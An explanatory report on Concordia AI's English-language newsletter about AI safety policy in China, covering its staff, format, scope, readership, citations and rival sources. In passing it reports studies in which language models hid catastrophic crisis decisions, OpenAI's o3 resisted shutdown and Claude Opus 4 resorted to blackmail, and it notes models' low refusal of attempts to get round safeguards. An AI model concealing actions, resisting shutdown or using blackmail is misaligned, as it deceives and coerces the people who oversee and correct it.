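# Concordia AI's "AI Safety in China" newsletter: its readers and influence in the West

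## What is the AI Safety in China newsletter, and who writes it?

*AI Safety in China* is a free English-language newsletter about how China deals with the dangers of artificial intelligence. Concordia AI (安远AI), a social enterprise in Beijing, has published it on Substack since 2023. The editors select recent Chinese policy documents, speeches, technical papers and expert essays, summarise them in English, and briefly assess what they mean. They focus most on frontier AI risks, the severe risks from the most capable models, such as help with biological weapons and loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop or correct it.

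Concordia AI advises on AI safety, runs tests and conferences, and wants China and other countries to cooperate on the subject, so it takes part in much of what the newsletter describes.

### Concordia AI

*AI Safety in China #1* lists three lines of work for Concordia AI: expert advice, support for people working on AI safety in China, and international cooperation. It also describes the organisation as "not affiliated to or funded by any government or political groups". That rules out state funding, but the issue names no donors or paying clients, so readers cannot tell from it how much of the other work is funded by fees for advice.

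Concordia AI's founder and chief executive is Brian Tse, a former investment banker at J.P. Morgan. According to SCAI's *Brian Tse* (2025), a biography from a Singapore conference on AI, he also advised the Partnership on AI, an industry and civil-society body. GovAI's *Brian Tse* lists him as head of "Concordia Consulting", the organisation's earlier name. Kwan Yee Ng, Concordia AI's head of international AI governance, worked on the international scientific report on advanced AI safety that followed the first global summit on the subject. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Kwan Yee Ng* mentions an earlier post at Peking University.

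Concordia AI also writes safety guidance with Chinese developers. It produced the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework with the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory. According to the episode notes for *Chinese AI*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview with Tse, this is China's first comprehensive framework for managing severe risks from general-purpose models. Concordia AI staff also contributed to a technical report evaluating more than twenty models across seven kinds of risk.

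A second version of the framework followed, and then a supplement on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Five people from Concordia AI and three from Z.AI, the developer of the GLM models, wrote the supplement, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). They went through the six stages of the earlier framework, from identifying risks to governing them, and marked the steps that fail once the weights are public. A developer can then no longer withdraw the model, monitor how people use it or make them install a fix. Tse and colleagues therefore want tests of dangerous capabilities to trigger precautions earlier than for a closed model.

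These partnerships overlap with what the newsletter covers. *AI Safety in China #26*, from April 2026, reported that TC260, the Chinese standards committee for cybersecurity, had set up a working group on AI safety. Its chair is Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory. The item does not mention that his lab and Concordia AI had written a framework together. Concordia AI joined the working group later that spring, and the editors announced this among their own news at the end of an update.

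Z.AI is a similar case. In August 2026, Gabriel Wagner, now the newsletter's most frequent named author, commented on the company's decision to hold back the weights of its GLM-5.3 model. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, citing Reuters, reports that he called it, to the best of his knowledge, the first delay that a Chinese lab had publicly justified on safety grounds. Tse and colleagues thank Wagner for feedback on the framework they wrote with Z.AI. So the editors sometimes report on partners without reminding the reader of the partnership. This doesn't prove that the coverage is slanted, and it doesn't conflict with the independence statement, which concerns governments and political groups.

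### From fortnightly issues to signed Briefs

The first issue appeared no earlier than 15 August 2023, the date of its newest item. It covered the previous three months, and the editors planned to publish about every two weeks after that, but they did not keep that pace for long. The copy of issue #19 on Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, is dated 2 April 2025, so the newsletter had averaged about one issue a month by then.

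At the top of Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), the editors explained that they had not published for three months because staff were busy with the AI Action Summit in Paris and other research, and said they planned to return to a monthly schedule. Over the following year they published an issue every seven or eight weeks, plus extras such as Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #25* came out on 2 February 2026 and #26 in April.

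Early issues had lists of topics as titles and closed with "Written by Concordia AI". In spring 2026 the editors dropped the number from the title and led with a single story. The post list of *AI Safety in China* shows numbers returning on 10 September with "Brief #28", so one of the posts in between presumably counts as #27. Briefs #29, #30 and #31 followed on 23 September, 15 October and 29 October, close to the fortnightly pace first promised in 2023. Wagner signed #29 alone and the other three with Erik Lindblad. The two also sign longer analyses, and Wagner alone wrote one on 30 September about whether it is safe for China to release its best models openly. Concordia AI announced seven new hires in April, which may have helped with the pace.

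### Inside an issue

Issue #19 is the fullest example of the older format. It opens with six one-sentence takeaways, followed by sections on international governance, domestic governance, technical research and expert opinion. Most policy items have three parts. Under "Background" (sometimes "Context"), the editors identify the speaker or institution and link to the source, often in both Chinese and English. They then summarise the content and give their own reading under "Implications".

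The lead item covered a speech by Ding Xuexiang, one of China's seven top leaders, at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 21 January 2025. The editors explained Ding's rank and reported that he had called unchecked global competition in AI a "gray rhino", a common term for a highly likely but neglected danger. They also reported that he had compared safety to the brakes that let a driver accelerate with confidence, and had called for sharing AI's benefits with poorer countries.

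The editors wrote that no one had applied that term to international AI competition before, that officials rarely use it, and that in finance its use had tended to accompany government action. They concluded that Ding's words "signal a heightened sense of concern" and that China still hopes to avoid an unconstrained arms race. A reader can check the quotation in minutes, but the claim that the phrase was new depends on the editors' knowledge of earlier speeches, and their conclusion about China's intentions is an interpretation of one leader's choice of words.

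Other items in the issue are more guarded. Chinese universities, labs and think tanks had just launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) as a counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. The editors wrote that it claimed government backing but that no government representative had publicly endorsed it, and they questioned its mandate at home and its ability to test models. They also noted that CAICT, a think tank under the industry ministry, had asked the 17 Chinese companies that signed safety commitments for details of implementation by 15 March. They took this as a sign of serious intent but called voluntary pledges inherently limited. They reported that the government work report from the legislature's annual meeting contained nothing on AI safety. Still, the word "signal" appears in the implications of at least four policy items. The editors were mostly reading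 official language for hints of later action, because they thought detailed measures on frontier safety "remain to be seen".

The issue covers its seven research papers differently, giving each a paragraph with no discussion of implications. One team tested 12 language models on 14,400 simulated decisions in crises such as war and found that many chose catastrophic actions and then tried to hide them. The editors attributed these findings to the researchers and did not assess the method.

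Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026), the unnumbered update from that spring, kept the three-part item under its new headline. Its lead story began with a regulation on AI companions, issued on 10 April by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates online content and generative AI, and four other agencies. The editors compared the final text with the December draft, article by article. The agencies had narrowed the scope to services offering continuous emotional interaction, replaced a duty for a human to take over in a crisis with a softer duty to intervene, and banned virtual partners for minors. The implication, which followed almost directly from these changes, was that regulators had removed requirements that industry would have found hard to meet and had strengthened child protection.

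The editors had to infer more from the second item. TC260 had published a 90-page report on AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, which listed 11 security threats and eight proposed standards. The editors noted that most of the threats were ordinary ones, such as data leaks and unauthorised use of tools, but described the proposed limits on autonomy and mechanisms for human intervention as "suggesting some concern about loss of human control". That is plausible, though engineers might want the same controls to stop a simple malfunction.

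The rest of the update covers new rules for ethics committees and a 13-page proposal by scholars in Nanjing for an AI law. It also describes five research papers in some detail and lists seven more by title. It ends with reading suggestions and news about Concordia AI.

The analyses have a looser structure. Wagner and Lindblad organised Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026), published on 22 May, around the questions of what the talks would cover, how Chinese policy circles saw them and what would come next. Most of the piece summarises statements by three scholars and one think tank, giving the date of each, with a warning that these views "do not reflect official government policy". It has no separate heading for implications, so Wagner and Lindblad's own judgements are mixed in with the facts.

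### What the newsletter covers and leaves out

The first issue defined the newsletter's scope as China's part in reducing AI risks, "particularly extreme risks from frontier AI models". Concordia AI's long survey reports have a narrower scope. *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) excludes lethal autonomous weapons and most of AI security, which it defines as the protection of model weights, data and buildings from attack. It does cover security topics that bear on frontier risks, such as the misuse of AI for cyberattacks.

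The newsletter does not follow that rule. *AI Safety in China #23* reported a Chinese vice minister's warning to the UN Security Council about an arms race in autonomous weapons. It also gave a long item to a TC260 standard on emergencies such as data leaks, poisoned training data and attacks that knock a service offline. *AI Safety in China #24* covered the discussion of military AI in China's arms control white paper, including its call to keep weapons under human control. The items on military AI summarised what officials told other countries and did not examine what the Chinese armed forces build or buy.

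The newsletter covers company news mainly when it relates to risk. For example, when the developers Z.AI and MiniMax filed to sell shares, issue #25 examined how their filings described AI safety. The range of topics has widened since 2023, and in 2026 it included jobs, export controls and emotional dependence on chatbots.

### Anquan

The scope is hard to define partly because the Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". English-speaking specialists tend to separate the two. Concordia AI's 2024 report defines safety as protection against broad harm from AI systems, through accidents or misuse, and security as protection of the systems themselves from attack. The phrase 人工智能安全 covers both, and the report uses "AI safety/security" where the meaning is unclear.

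Other translators have the same trouble. TC260 chose "safety" for the English title of its *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024). DataGuidance's *China* (2024), a legal news item about that document, uses "safety" in its headline and "Security" in its first sentence. Jeffrey Ding, who translates Chinese writing on AI, used both words, separated by a slash, in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*.

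The newsletter varies in how it uses "safety" and "security". Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20* (2025) translates an official slogan as "safe/secure, reliable, and controllable" but uses only "safe" a few lines later. *AI Safety in China #21* calls a set of national standards "AI security" standards and explains that they deal with current harms, not frontier risks. This is more helpful because it tells the reader which dangers the standards cover.

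The choice of translation matters most where the source is brief. Issue #19 reports that China's revised national emergency plan lists "AI safety" next to animal epidemics, cybersecurity and financial anomalies. If the Chinese text has the usual phrase, "AI security" would be an equally fair translation, but less exciting to a reader worried about loss of control. *Anquan* can also cover political content. The first category of incident in the TC260 emergency standard is "content security", meaning harmful and illegal information. *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), an essay from China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media, argues that parts of the state's idea of AI safety and security are "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies". An English reader who sees only "safety" may not realise that the same Chinese word covers all these aims.

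### The reports, the talks and the rest of the Substack

The State of AI Safety in China reports are a separate publication with a similar name. The first, from October 2023, had about 160 pages, according to *New report on the state of AI safety in China* (2023), a forum post that reproduced its summary. The second, from May 2024, was a 107-slide deck, and others followed in 2025 and on 14 July 2026. The reports come out less often than the newsletter, survey the whole field, and state their selection rules. For instance, to count as a key research group in 2024, a group needed a researcher among the last two or three authors of at least three frontier safety papers. The newsletter's editors instead choose papers they find noteworthy, and usually tell readers that these are only a subset.

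Tse and Ng also discussed Chinese policy on Carnegie Council's podcast *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), which has the same title as the reports. In October 2026, a Concordia AI delegation briefed employees at OpenAI's headquarters. *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks* (Maxwell, 2026) describes the visit.

Besides regular issues and analyses, the Substack site carries notices of new reports, accounts of conferences, and results from Concordia AI's risk monitor. By mid-2026 the monitor compared 47 models on capability and safety, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*. The opening of *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S.*, an opinion piece by Tse for *TIME*, is also on the site. A link to the site may therefore lead to something other than a news digest.

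## Who reads and cites the newsletter?

The newsletter had more than 1,000 subscribers in spring 2026, according to a label on one of its Substack pages that Longterm Wiki copied on 30 April. Such labels round down, so the true number may have been much higher. Subscriber numbers also don't measure readership, because anyone can read the posts without subscribing, people forward the emails to colleagues, and some subscribers never open them.

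There appears to be no published survey of the readership, so outsiders can't tell how many subscribers live in the West, or how many work in government, at AI companies or in universities. The easiest readers to identify are those who cite the newsletter, mostly specialists in Chinese AI policy.

### Likes and restacks

By 24 November 2026, the five posts that Concordia AI had published in September and October had between 12 and 35 likes each on Substack. Posts from the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter*, a fortnightly digest of general AI news from an American nonprofit, had between 16 and 56 over the autumn. The figures closest in date for Jeffrey Ding's ChinAI are from the spring, when five issues had between 17 and 59 likes, according to *ChinAI Newsletter*, its entry in the newsletter directory Reletter.

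| Newsletter | Posts | Likes, range | Likes, median | Restacks, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Safety in China* | 5, September to October 2026 | 12–35 | 16 | 6 |
| *AI Safety Newsletter* | 7, September to November 2026 | 16–56 | 30 | 4 |
| ChinAI | 5, spring 2026 | 17–59 | 25 | no clear figure |

A typical post in *AI Safety in China* got about half as many likes as an issue of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, but slightly more restacks. Its readers may be more inclined to share it, though the numbers are so small that a few enthusiastic colleagues could account for the difference.

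The like counts are more useful for comparing the newsletter's own posts. Wagner's analysis of open models was the most popular post of the autumn, with 35 likes. The four Briefs got between 12 and 20. Updates on Concordia AI's risk monitor got six likes in May and four in August. Issue #19 had only nine likes a year after it came out, so the newsletter has probably gained some readers since then.

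Likes are a weak measure of readership. A reader who gets the newsletter by email can finish it without clicking anything, and an official may prefer not to be seen approving of a post about China. The posts had also been online for different lengths of time when the likes were counted. The totals don't distinguish students from people who draft policy.

Reletter also reports that ChinAI has hundreds of paying subscribers. Paying is voluntary, since everyone gets the same issues. Usually only a small share of readers pay for something they can get for free, so ChinAI's full list probably has many thousands of subscribers.

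### Citations in policy research

Five English-language works on AI policy, published between 2024 and 2026, give a better idea of how specialists use the newsletter. All five are about China and the risks of AI, so they are the kind of work most likely to cite it.

The earliest paper, *Chinese AISI Counterparts* (Elmgren and Guest, 2024), relies on the newsletter most. Elmgren and Guest wrote it for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, and looked for Chinese institutions with government links that did similar work to the British and American AI safety institutes. To collect names, they went systematically through three sets of English-language sources: a series by Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank; a chapter of Angela Zhang's book on how China regulates big technology companies; and Concordia AI's publications,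 which a footnote lists as the newsletter and the first two State of AI Safety in China reports. They then searched in Mandarin on Google, on the Chinese search engine Sogou and across government websites.

Elmgren and Guest's reference list includes the newsletter's home page and five of its posts, compared with three issues of ChinAI. Several of the links lead to a single item within an issue, including one in issue #6 about a government think tank's report on governing large models. They also list that report in the original Chinese, so they did not rely on the English summary alone. They left out most academic and company research, but recommend the 2024 report and a September 2024 newsletter post, "China's AI Safety Evaluations Ecosystem", for an overview of it.

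The search seems to have worked. After China announced CnAISDA, IAPS noted on its web page for *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts* that the paper had described most of the institutions in the new network. It is impossible to say how much the newsletter contributed, because the Mandarin searches could have found the same names.

Concordia AI also supplied some of the evidence itself. Elmgren and Guest mention CAICT's effort to collect good practice from developers, run jointly with Concordia AI, as an example of CAICT's work on frontier risks. They cite a speech by Zhou Bowen that Concordia AI posted on YouTube to show that he worries about loss of control. They recommend both CAICT and Zhou's laboratory as promising partners for foreign institutes.

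*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) also cites the September 2024 post. The paper, presented at FAccT, an academic conference on fairness and accountability in computing, compares 44 American and Chinese policy and company documents to find subjects that the two countries could usefully discuss. It cites the post once, together with a technical report from the Chinese developer Baichuan, to support the point that Baichuan had published tests of alignment and general capability but none of dangerous capabilities. The researchers finished their analysis by June 2024, three months before the post came out, so the post can only have helped them with the writing.

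The 2023 State of AI Safety in China report mattered much more to this paper. Siddiqui and colleagues took their government documents from that report and the Digital Policy Alert database. They found at least moderate agreement between the two countries on every major category of risk except privacy. A survey of AI safety is likely to favour documents that discuss safety, so using the report may have made the agreement look a little wider than it is, though the second source would have reduced this effect.

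By contrast, Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, cite no newsletter posts, though they use other work by Concordia AI. They propose that Chinese regulators should require developers to decide in advance which safeguards they will apply once a model reaches a dangerous level of capability. They cite the 2025 State of AI Safety in China report for the finding that only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published risk evaluation results. They also describe at length the risk management framework that Concordia AI wrote with Shanghai AI Laboratory, including its "yellow lines" for early warning and "red lines" for unacceptable risk.

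The newsletter had covered much of the news that Zhang and colleagues discuss, such as the national emergency plan, the safety commitments signed by 17 companies and TC260's guidance on AI emergencies, but in each case they cite the Chinese document. They also translate a phrase in the emergency plan as "artificial intelligence security", where the newsletter has "AI safety". Four of the six authors work or study at Chinese universities, and the team used language models to translate sources. Once researchers like these know about a document, they don't need an English summary of it. They might still hear about it from a newsletter, but that wouldn't appear in a reference list.

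Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) also did most of their own research for *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, a Carnegie Endowment paper on CnAISDA. They drew on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language media reports and Party documents. They present Concordia AI as a participant, describing it as an organisation that had begun to convene safety discussions in China and mentioning its employee Kwan Yee Ng's work on the International AI Safety Report. They also cite the 2024 IAPS paper in their profile of the Tsinghua professor Xue Lan.

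*Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), published by MIRI, in turn cites the Carnegie paper in its notes, along with the *South China Morning Post* and the *Global Times*. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is an American nonprofit that works on the danger of AI systems more intelligent than humans. A chain of citations thus runs from the newsletter through IAPS and Carnegie to MIRI. That doesn't mean that any particular claim passed along the whole chain, since the researchers at each stage added their own sources.

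The four papers also come from one circle of colleagues. Elmgren and Guest thank Wagner for his comments, along with Saad Siddiqui and Scott Singer, who each led one of the later papers. Siddiqui and colleagues thank Elmgren, Guest and Singer, and also Jason Zhou, who wrote the 2025 State of AI Safety in China report with Wagner, Ng and Tse. Zhang and colleagues thank Siddiqui and Zhou. These ties make the papers weaker evidence of a wide readership than if they had come from strangers. But the papers do show that people who work full-time on the subject, and could turn to others, trust Concordia AI enough to build on its publications and ask its staff to check their drafts.

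### Forums, reference sites and the press

Outside the think tanks, it is easier to find people sharing Concordia AI's long reports than its newsletter. In *New report on the state of AI safety in China*, a user shared the first report's summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site used by many people concerned about AI risk, and wrote that it looked "quite informative".

The forum also has readers who want a guide to the whole field. The *China x AI Reference List* (2025) was compiled to gather the key resources for learning about China, AI safety and policy, because existing lists seemed either brief or out of date. It was first published in February 2024 and updated in August 2025. A list that goes eighteen months between updates suits books and long reports better than a digest of recent news, which loses much of its value within a few months.

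Longterm Wiki cites issue #19 of the newsletter on one page, about China's regulatory framework for AI. It gives the issue a credibility rating of two out of five, with a warning about "inconsistent editorial standards". The site applies this rating to Substack as a whole, and nobody at the wiki seems to have assessed the issue itself. Still, a newcomer who finds the newsletter this way may trust it less than a PDF report by the same people.

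Journalists can get what they need by calling the staff. In August, for example, Reuters reported a comment from Wagner on Z.AI. The newsletter's first Brief to list the staged release of GLM-5.3 among its topics did not come out until 10 September. The reporter wanted a quick judgement, and a newsletter that appears every two weeks at best is too slow for that. Some reporters may learn whom to call by reading it, but this rarely appears in news stories.

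Broadcasters have also interviewed Concordia AI's staff. The Carnegie Council introduced its podcast interview with Tse and Ng by saying that AI safety is "much more advanced in China than is generally appreciated", which is close to the message of Concordia AI's own publications. Listeners who took that view from the interview may never have seen the newsletter.

### Direct contact with Western institutions

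Some of the most influential people who hear from Concordia AI do so in person. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, it held a forum on the safety of frontier models and AI agents. The speakers included Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who leads the International AI Safety Report, and Alondra Nelson, a former White House science adviser. Concordia AI published the main points on its Substack in August, and the post received 13 likes. Likes are a poor measure of the discussion's reach, since the speakers and audience didn't need a summary.

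The October briefing at OpenAI is stronger evidence of access, since relations between China and the United States made such meetings delicate. But the invitation could have come through, for example, a shared contact, a conference or one of the reports. Crediting the newsletter would require evidence that somebody at OpenAI read it before the visit or used it afterwards.

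## How does it differ from other English-language sources on Chinese AI?

People who follow Chinese AI in English have several free sources besides *AI Safety in China*. The main ones are ChinAI, a newsletter of translations; DigiChina, a Stanford project on technology policy; translations by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University; and papers by Matt Sheehan and his colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment. Their editors work in the United States and cover far more than safety, while Concordia AI's editors work in Beijing and cover severe risks more closely.

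### Sources that translate

Jeffrey Ding, an assistant professor of political science at George Washington University, has written ChinAI since 2018. He publishes nearly every week, and put out eight issues in the nine weeks from 16 March to 11 May 2026. In the description of ChinAI's podcast feed, he says he is betting that "the people with the most knowledge and insight are Chinese people themselves" writing in Chinese. He usually translates one article or report, puts the English text in a Google document, and sends readers a page or two of takeaways with four recommended links.

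Every eighth issue, Ding lists a batch of Chinese articles and lets readers vote on what he should translate. In ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, from early 2026, he admitted that he had hoped for a piece about people who resist AI, but readers overwhelmingly chose the think-tank report. He added that he doesn't really keep up with breaking news on AI governance. That spring he covered cameras in university classrooms, a new DeepSeek model, and a partnership between MiniMax and Alibaba's cloud business.

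CSET publishes English translations of whole Chinese documents, with little commentary, mainly for people who work on technology and national security. Its Emerging Technology Observatory also runs AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies that includes the English text of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (V1.0)*, with a warning that footnotes and tables may be missing. CSET still had a translation manager, Ben Murphy, in March 2026, so its translation work was presumably continuing.

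DigiChina combines translation with analysis and publishes irregularly. Its email archive has only about five emails between August 2023 and May 2025. Its website also has guides to particular laws, a lexicon entry on how people in China discuss AI agents, and a December 2025 paper on Chinese open-weight models.

In March 2026, DigiChina's editors asked specialists what stood out in China's new five-year plan. The answers in *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) ranged from solar power to cybersecurity. Martin Chorzempa, an economist, counted 52 mentions of AI, up from six in the previous plan. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China argued that American export controls were pushing officials to get more out of the computing power they already had. Neither point is about safety, but both help explain the conditions in which Chinese developers work.

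Readers who want only official texts have two further options. CSIS, a Washington think tank, translates material from China's leaders and adds short introductions. zh-ai-community's *China AI Policy* indexes 40 official documents and summarises those without an English translation. By late October 2026 it included version 3.0 of TC260's safety framework, released on 14 September.

### Carnegie's method

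Carnegie's researchers publish less often and go deeper. In *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, Sheehan (2023) used what he called "reverse engineering" to study three sets of rules, on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI. He set out to break them into their terms, concepts and requirements, and then trace each one back through ministries, companies, scholars and the press.

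For example, he traced the term "algorithmic recommendation" in state media to a 2017 Communist Party backlash against ByteDance, whose apps let algorithms choose the news people saw. He also found that regulators adopted the term "deep synthesis" after Tencent had popularised it as a less alarming name for deepfakes. A digest can report what a new rule requires, but it rarely has space for this kind of history.

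Long papers go out of date quickly. Sheehan analysed a draft of the generative AI rules that required training data and outputs to be "true and accurate". Soon after he published, the government issued a much less restrictive final version, and Carnegie added a note to the paper. Readers can easily check his interpretation of the rules, because he lists the main policy documents with links to the Chinese originals and, in most cases, to English translations.

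Carnegie's researchers also talk to people involved. In a 2026 ChinaTalk interview, *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, Sheehan said he had asked some of them why the second version of TC260's framework gave more space to misuse and loss of control. They told him they were thinking about these risks but didn't yet know what they thought. A reader couldn't get that answer by comparing the two versions, but Sheehan didn't name them, so nobody else can check it.

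### Broader and newer newsletters

ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast hosted by Jordan Schneider, consists largely of interviews and covers chips, diplomacy and Chinese politics. Sheehan appeared on one episode with Julian Gewirtz, a former senior director for China on the US National Security Council. When Sheehan tried out a theory about why Chinese officials worry less than Americans about terrorists using AI, both Schneider and Gewirtz called it a bad take and explained why. Readers of *AI Safety in China* get the editors' interpretation and seldom see anyone argue with it.

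The closest substitute for the newsletter is the China AI Bulletin. Its publisher, the Safe AI Forum, is an American nonprofit that promotes international cooperation on extreme AI risks. In *Welcome to the China AI Bulletin*, the Safe AI Forum promises an issue every two weeks, with a summary that takes a minute or less to read. Like Concordia AI's newsletter, the bulletin covers safety research and Chinese and international governance, but it also regularly covers new models, chips and trade restrictions. Ding linked to its third issue on 4 May 2026, so it probably started that spring. The Safe AI Forum, like Concordia AI, is active in the field it covers. It helps to organise the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and foreign scientists.

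| Source | Translation or summary | Breadth | Authors' location and access | Stated aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Safety in China* | Summaries, with links to originals | Mostly severe risks | Beijing; works with Chinese labs and standards bodies | Reduce AI risks through cooperation |
| ChinAI | Full or partial translations, with commentary | Almost anything about AI in China | Washington; mainly published Chinese writing | Let Chinese writers explain Chinese AI |
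| DigiChina | Both, plus expert forums | All technology policy | Stanford and outside contributors | Understand Chinese technology policy |
| CSET | Full translations | Technology and security | Washington; published documents | Inform policymakers |
| Sheehan and colleagues | Long analyses | AI policy and its origins | Washington; fieldwork and interviews | Explain and predict Chinese regulation |
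| China AI Bulletin | Summaries | Models, safety, policy and trade | US nonprofit; primary Chinese documents | Inform work on AI coordination and competition |

Most documents are now online, so being in China helps less with finding them than with knowing which ones people there take seriously. Concordia AI's staff can ask the people who draft standards or run the tests, while Ding relies mostly on what Chinese authors choose to publish. Foreign researchers can partly make up for distance by travelling. Graham Webster, DigiChina's editor-in-chief, went to the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai and discussed it afterwards in Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking China's Global AI Governance Plan*. But authors based abroad probably have more freedom to criticise Chinese institutions, because they don't need to keep working with them.

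### Two accounts of a CAICT report

CAICT published two reports on AI safety with nearly the same title. Issue #24 of *AI Safety in China* covered the first, dated 24 November 2025. In early 2026, Ding's readers voted for the second, dated January 2026.

Ding wrote about the November report on 16 March, in issue #351 of ChinAI. He described a 40-page PDF, while Concordia AI's editors gave the length as 58 pages. They were almost certainly describing the same report, because both accounts give the same results for 15 coding models: one had a "controllable" level of risk, three were low risk, nine medium and two high.

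Concordia AI's editors focused on how CAICT ranked dangers. CAICT proposed prioritizing them by the severity of the harm, its likelihood and the maturity of the technology. It gave medium priority to data leaks from chatbots, which are likely but less severe. It ranked loss of control lower, at "medium-low", because it considered this unlikely in the near term, though extremely severe. CAICT still recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

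The editors also gave detailed results from the coding tests. Non-experts got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and the models refused fewer than 40% of the more advanced attempts to get round their safeguards. The editors commented that it was surprising that CAICT had left out chemical, biological and nuclear risks, since its president had previously stressed their importance. Readers would need to know CAICT well to notice that omission.

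Ding, who said he had read only half of the report, left out the ranking of loss of control. But he included facts about the tests that the newsletter's editors had omitted. Nine of the models came from Alibaba, four from Zhipu (now Z.AI) and two from DeepSeek. CAICT had made most of the results anonymous, so developers and customers can't use those results to find out which models are unsafe.

He also picked out findings that had little to do with frontier risks. CAICT and Ant Group, a financial technology company, had tested DeepSeek's R1 and found that 6% of its reasoning touched on sensitive categories. They called this a new kind of "content security risk". Researchers at Peking University had found that a short question about mathematical trees could make R1 reason endlessly. In the same issue, Ding corrected his earlier claim that CAICT's safety tests were becoming narrower, because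 he had missed the coding tests.

Readers of the newsletter would learn that a major Chinese think tank took loss of control seriously but didn't treat it as urgent, while readers of ChinAI would learn more about the tests and the state's concern with sensitive content. Neither account gives CAICT's full wording on loss of control or shows how much of the report is about it. Readers need the report itself for that, and Ding's issue links to an English translation.

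The January report shows how much a short account can leave out. Ding translated the first half of a slide version and mentioned "value alignment lapses" among the unknown risks. The matching sentence in the full Chinese text, CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2025), also mentions technology getting out of control. Several pages later, CAICT describes an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model resisted being shut down in 7 of 100 tests, and another in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail 84% of the time. It also mentions, in passing, how hard it is to estimate the chance of someone using AI for biological or chemical weapons, a subject that Concordia AI's editors had missed in the November report.

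The experiments take up about one page of CAICT's report, which is more than 40 pages long. Most of the rest is practical advice for companies on managing risk, cleaning training data and testing models, followed by examples from industries such as banking and health care. A summary can mislead by leaving out the extreme risks, or by reporting little else and making CAICT seem preoccupied with them.

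### How the sources use one another

The people behind these sources read and recommend one another's work. Ding recommended Concordia AI's first State of AI Safety in China report in ChinAI. He has also linked to the China AI Bulletin and, in *CAICT's 7th Batch of AI Model Evaluations*, to Carnegie's work on the roots of China's AI regulations. Murphy, CSET's translation manager, wrote for DigiChina's forum on the five-year plan. ChinaTalk gave CSET its first "think tank of the year" award.

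Concordia AI's Gabriel Wagner helped compile the *China x AI Reference List*, with feedback from Ding and Wagner's colleague Jason Zhou. These connections help readers find good work, but they also mean that when two newsletters highlight the same document, one editor may have found it through the other. Their agreement is then weaker evidence that the document matters in China.

The reading list in issue #24 of the newsletter had three items: an academic paper, an essay by the American policy writer Dean Ball and a news article. None of them came from ChinAI, DigiChina, CSET or Carnegie.

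Someone who read only *AI Safety in China* would miss much of what AI means to people in China who don't work on safety. In May 2026, for example, Ding's list of candidate articles included one about former employers demanding money from young AI workers and another about universities dropping more than 5,000 degree programmes in five years. They would also get less of the economic background that DigiChina's contributors provide, and less of the history behind a regulation. Most importantly, they would depend on the editors' choice of passages unless they followed the links to the originals.

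However, ChinAI would be a poor replacement for anyone mainly interested in severe risks, because Ding and his readers may not choose the relevant documents. In issue #24 alone, Concordia AI's editors also covered a Chinese test of AI hacking, in which none of seven models got past real cyber defences. They summarised an essay by Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, who wants to give the central government the power to suspend development of AI that could threaten human survival. They added that Chinese lawyers disagree on whether the country needs a comprehensive AI law.

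## Is Chinese interest in AI safety genuine, and does the newsletter show it fairly?

The answer depends on which group in China is meant. Chinese scientists may fear losing control of advanced AI while the Communist Party's leaders care mostly about economic growth. Both groups may also be worried without changing what developers do. Many writers use evidence about one group to draw conclusions about "China" as a whole.

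Brian Tse argued in *TIME* that China takes AI safety seriously, and MIRI collected what it called promising signals. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic, wrote that "China cares about the same safety risks as us." Alex Colville, a researcher at China Media Project, quotes Clark and disagrees, arguing that the Chinese state puts political control first when it talks about AI safety.

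### Scientists and their papers

The evidence of genuine concern is strongest for a small group of senior scientists. In 2021 Gao Wen, who directs a large Chinese AI laboratory, co-wrote a paper on AI with human-level general abilities. He and his co-authors argued that such a system might keep improving itself until it far surpassed people, and that without countermeasures the result would "inevitably be catastrophic". *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing* (Sheehan, 2024) treats the paper as an early sign of worry among influential scientists. Gao's paper came out two years before the first global summit on AI safety, so it is hard to explain as diplomacy.

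At the 2024 World AI Conference in Shanghai, Gao described such systems as a distant possibility. At the same event, Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, said that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". Singer and colleagues, who quote Yao in their paper on CnAISDA, think the concern of Yao and his allies is authentic but call it a minority position in a policy world focused on development.

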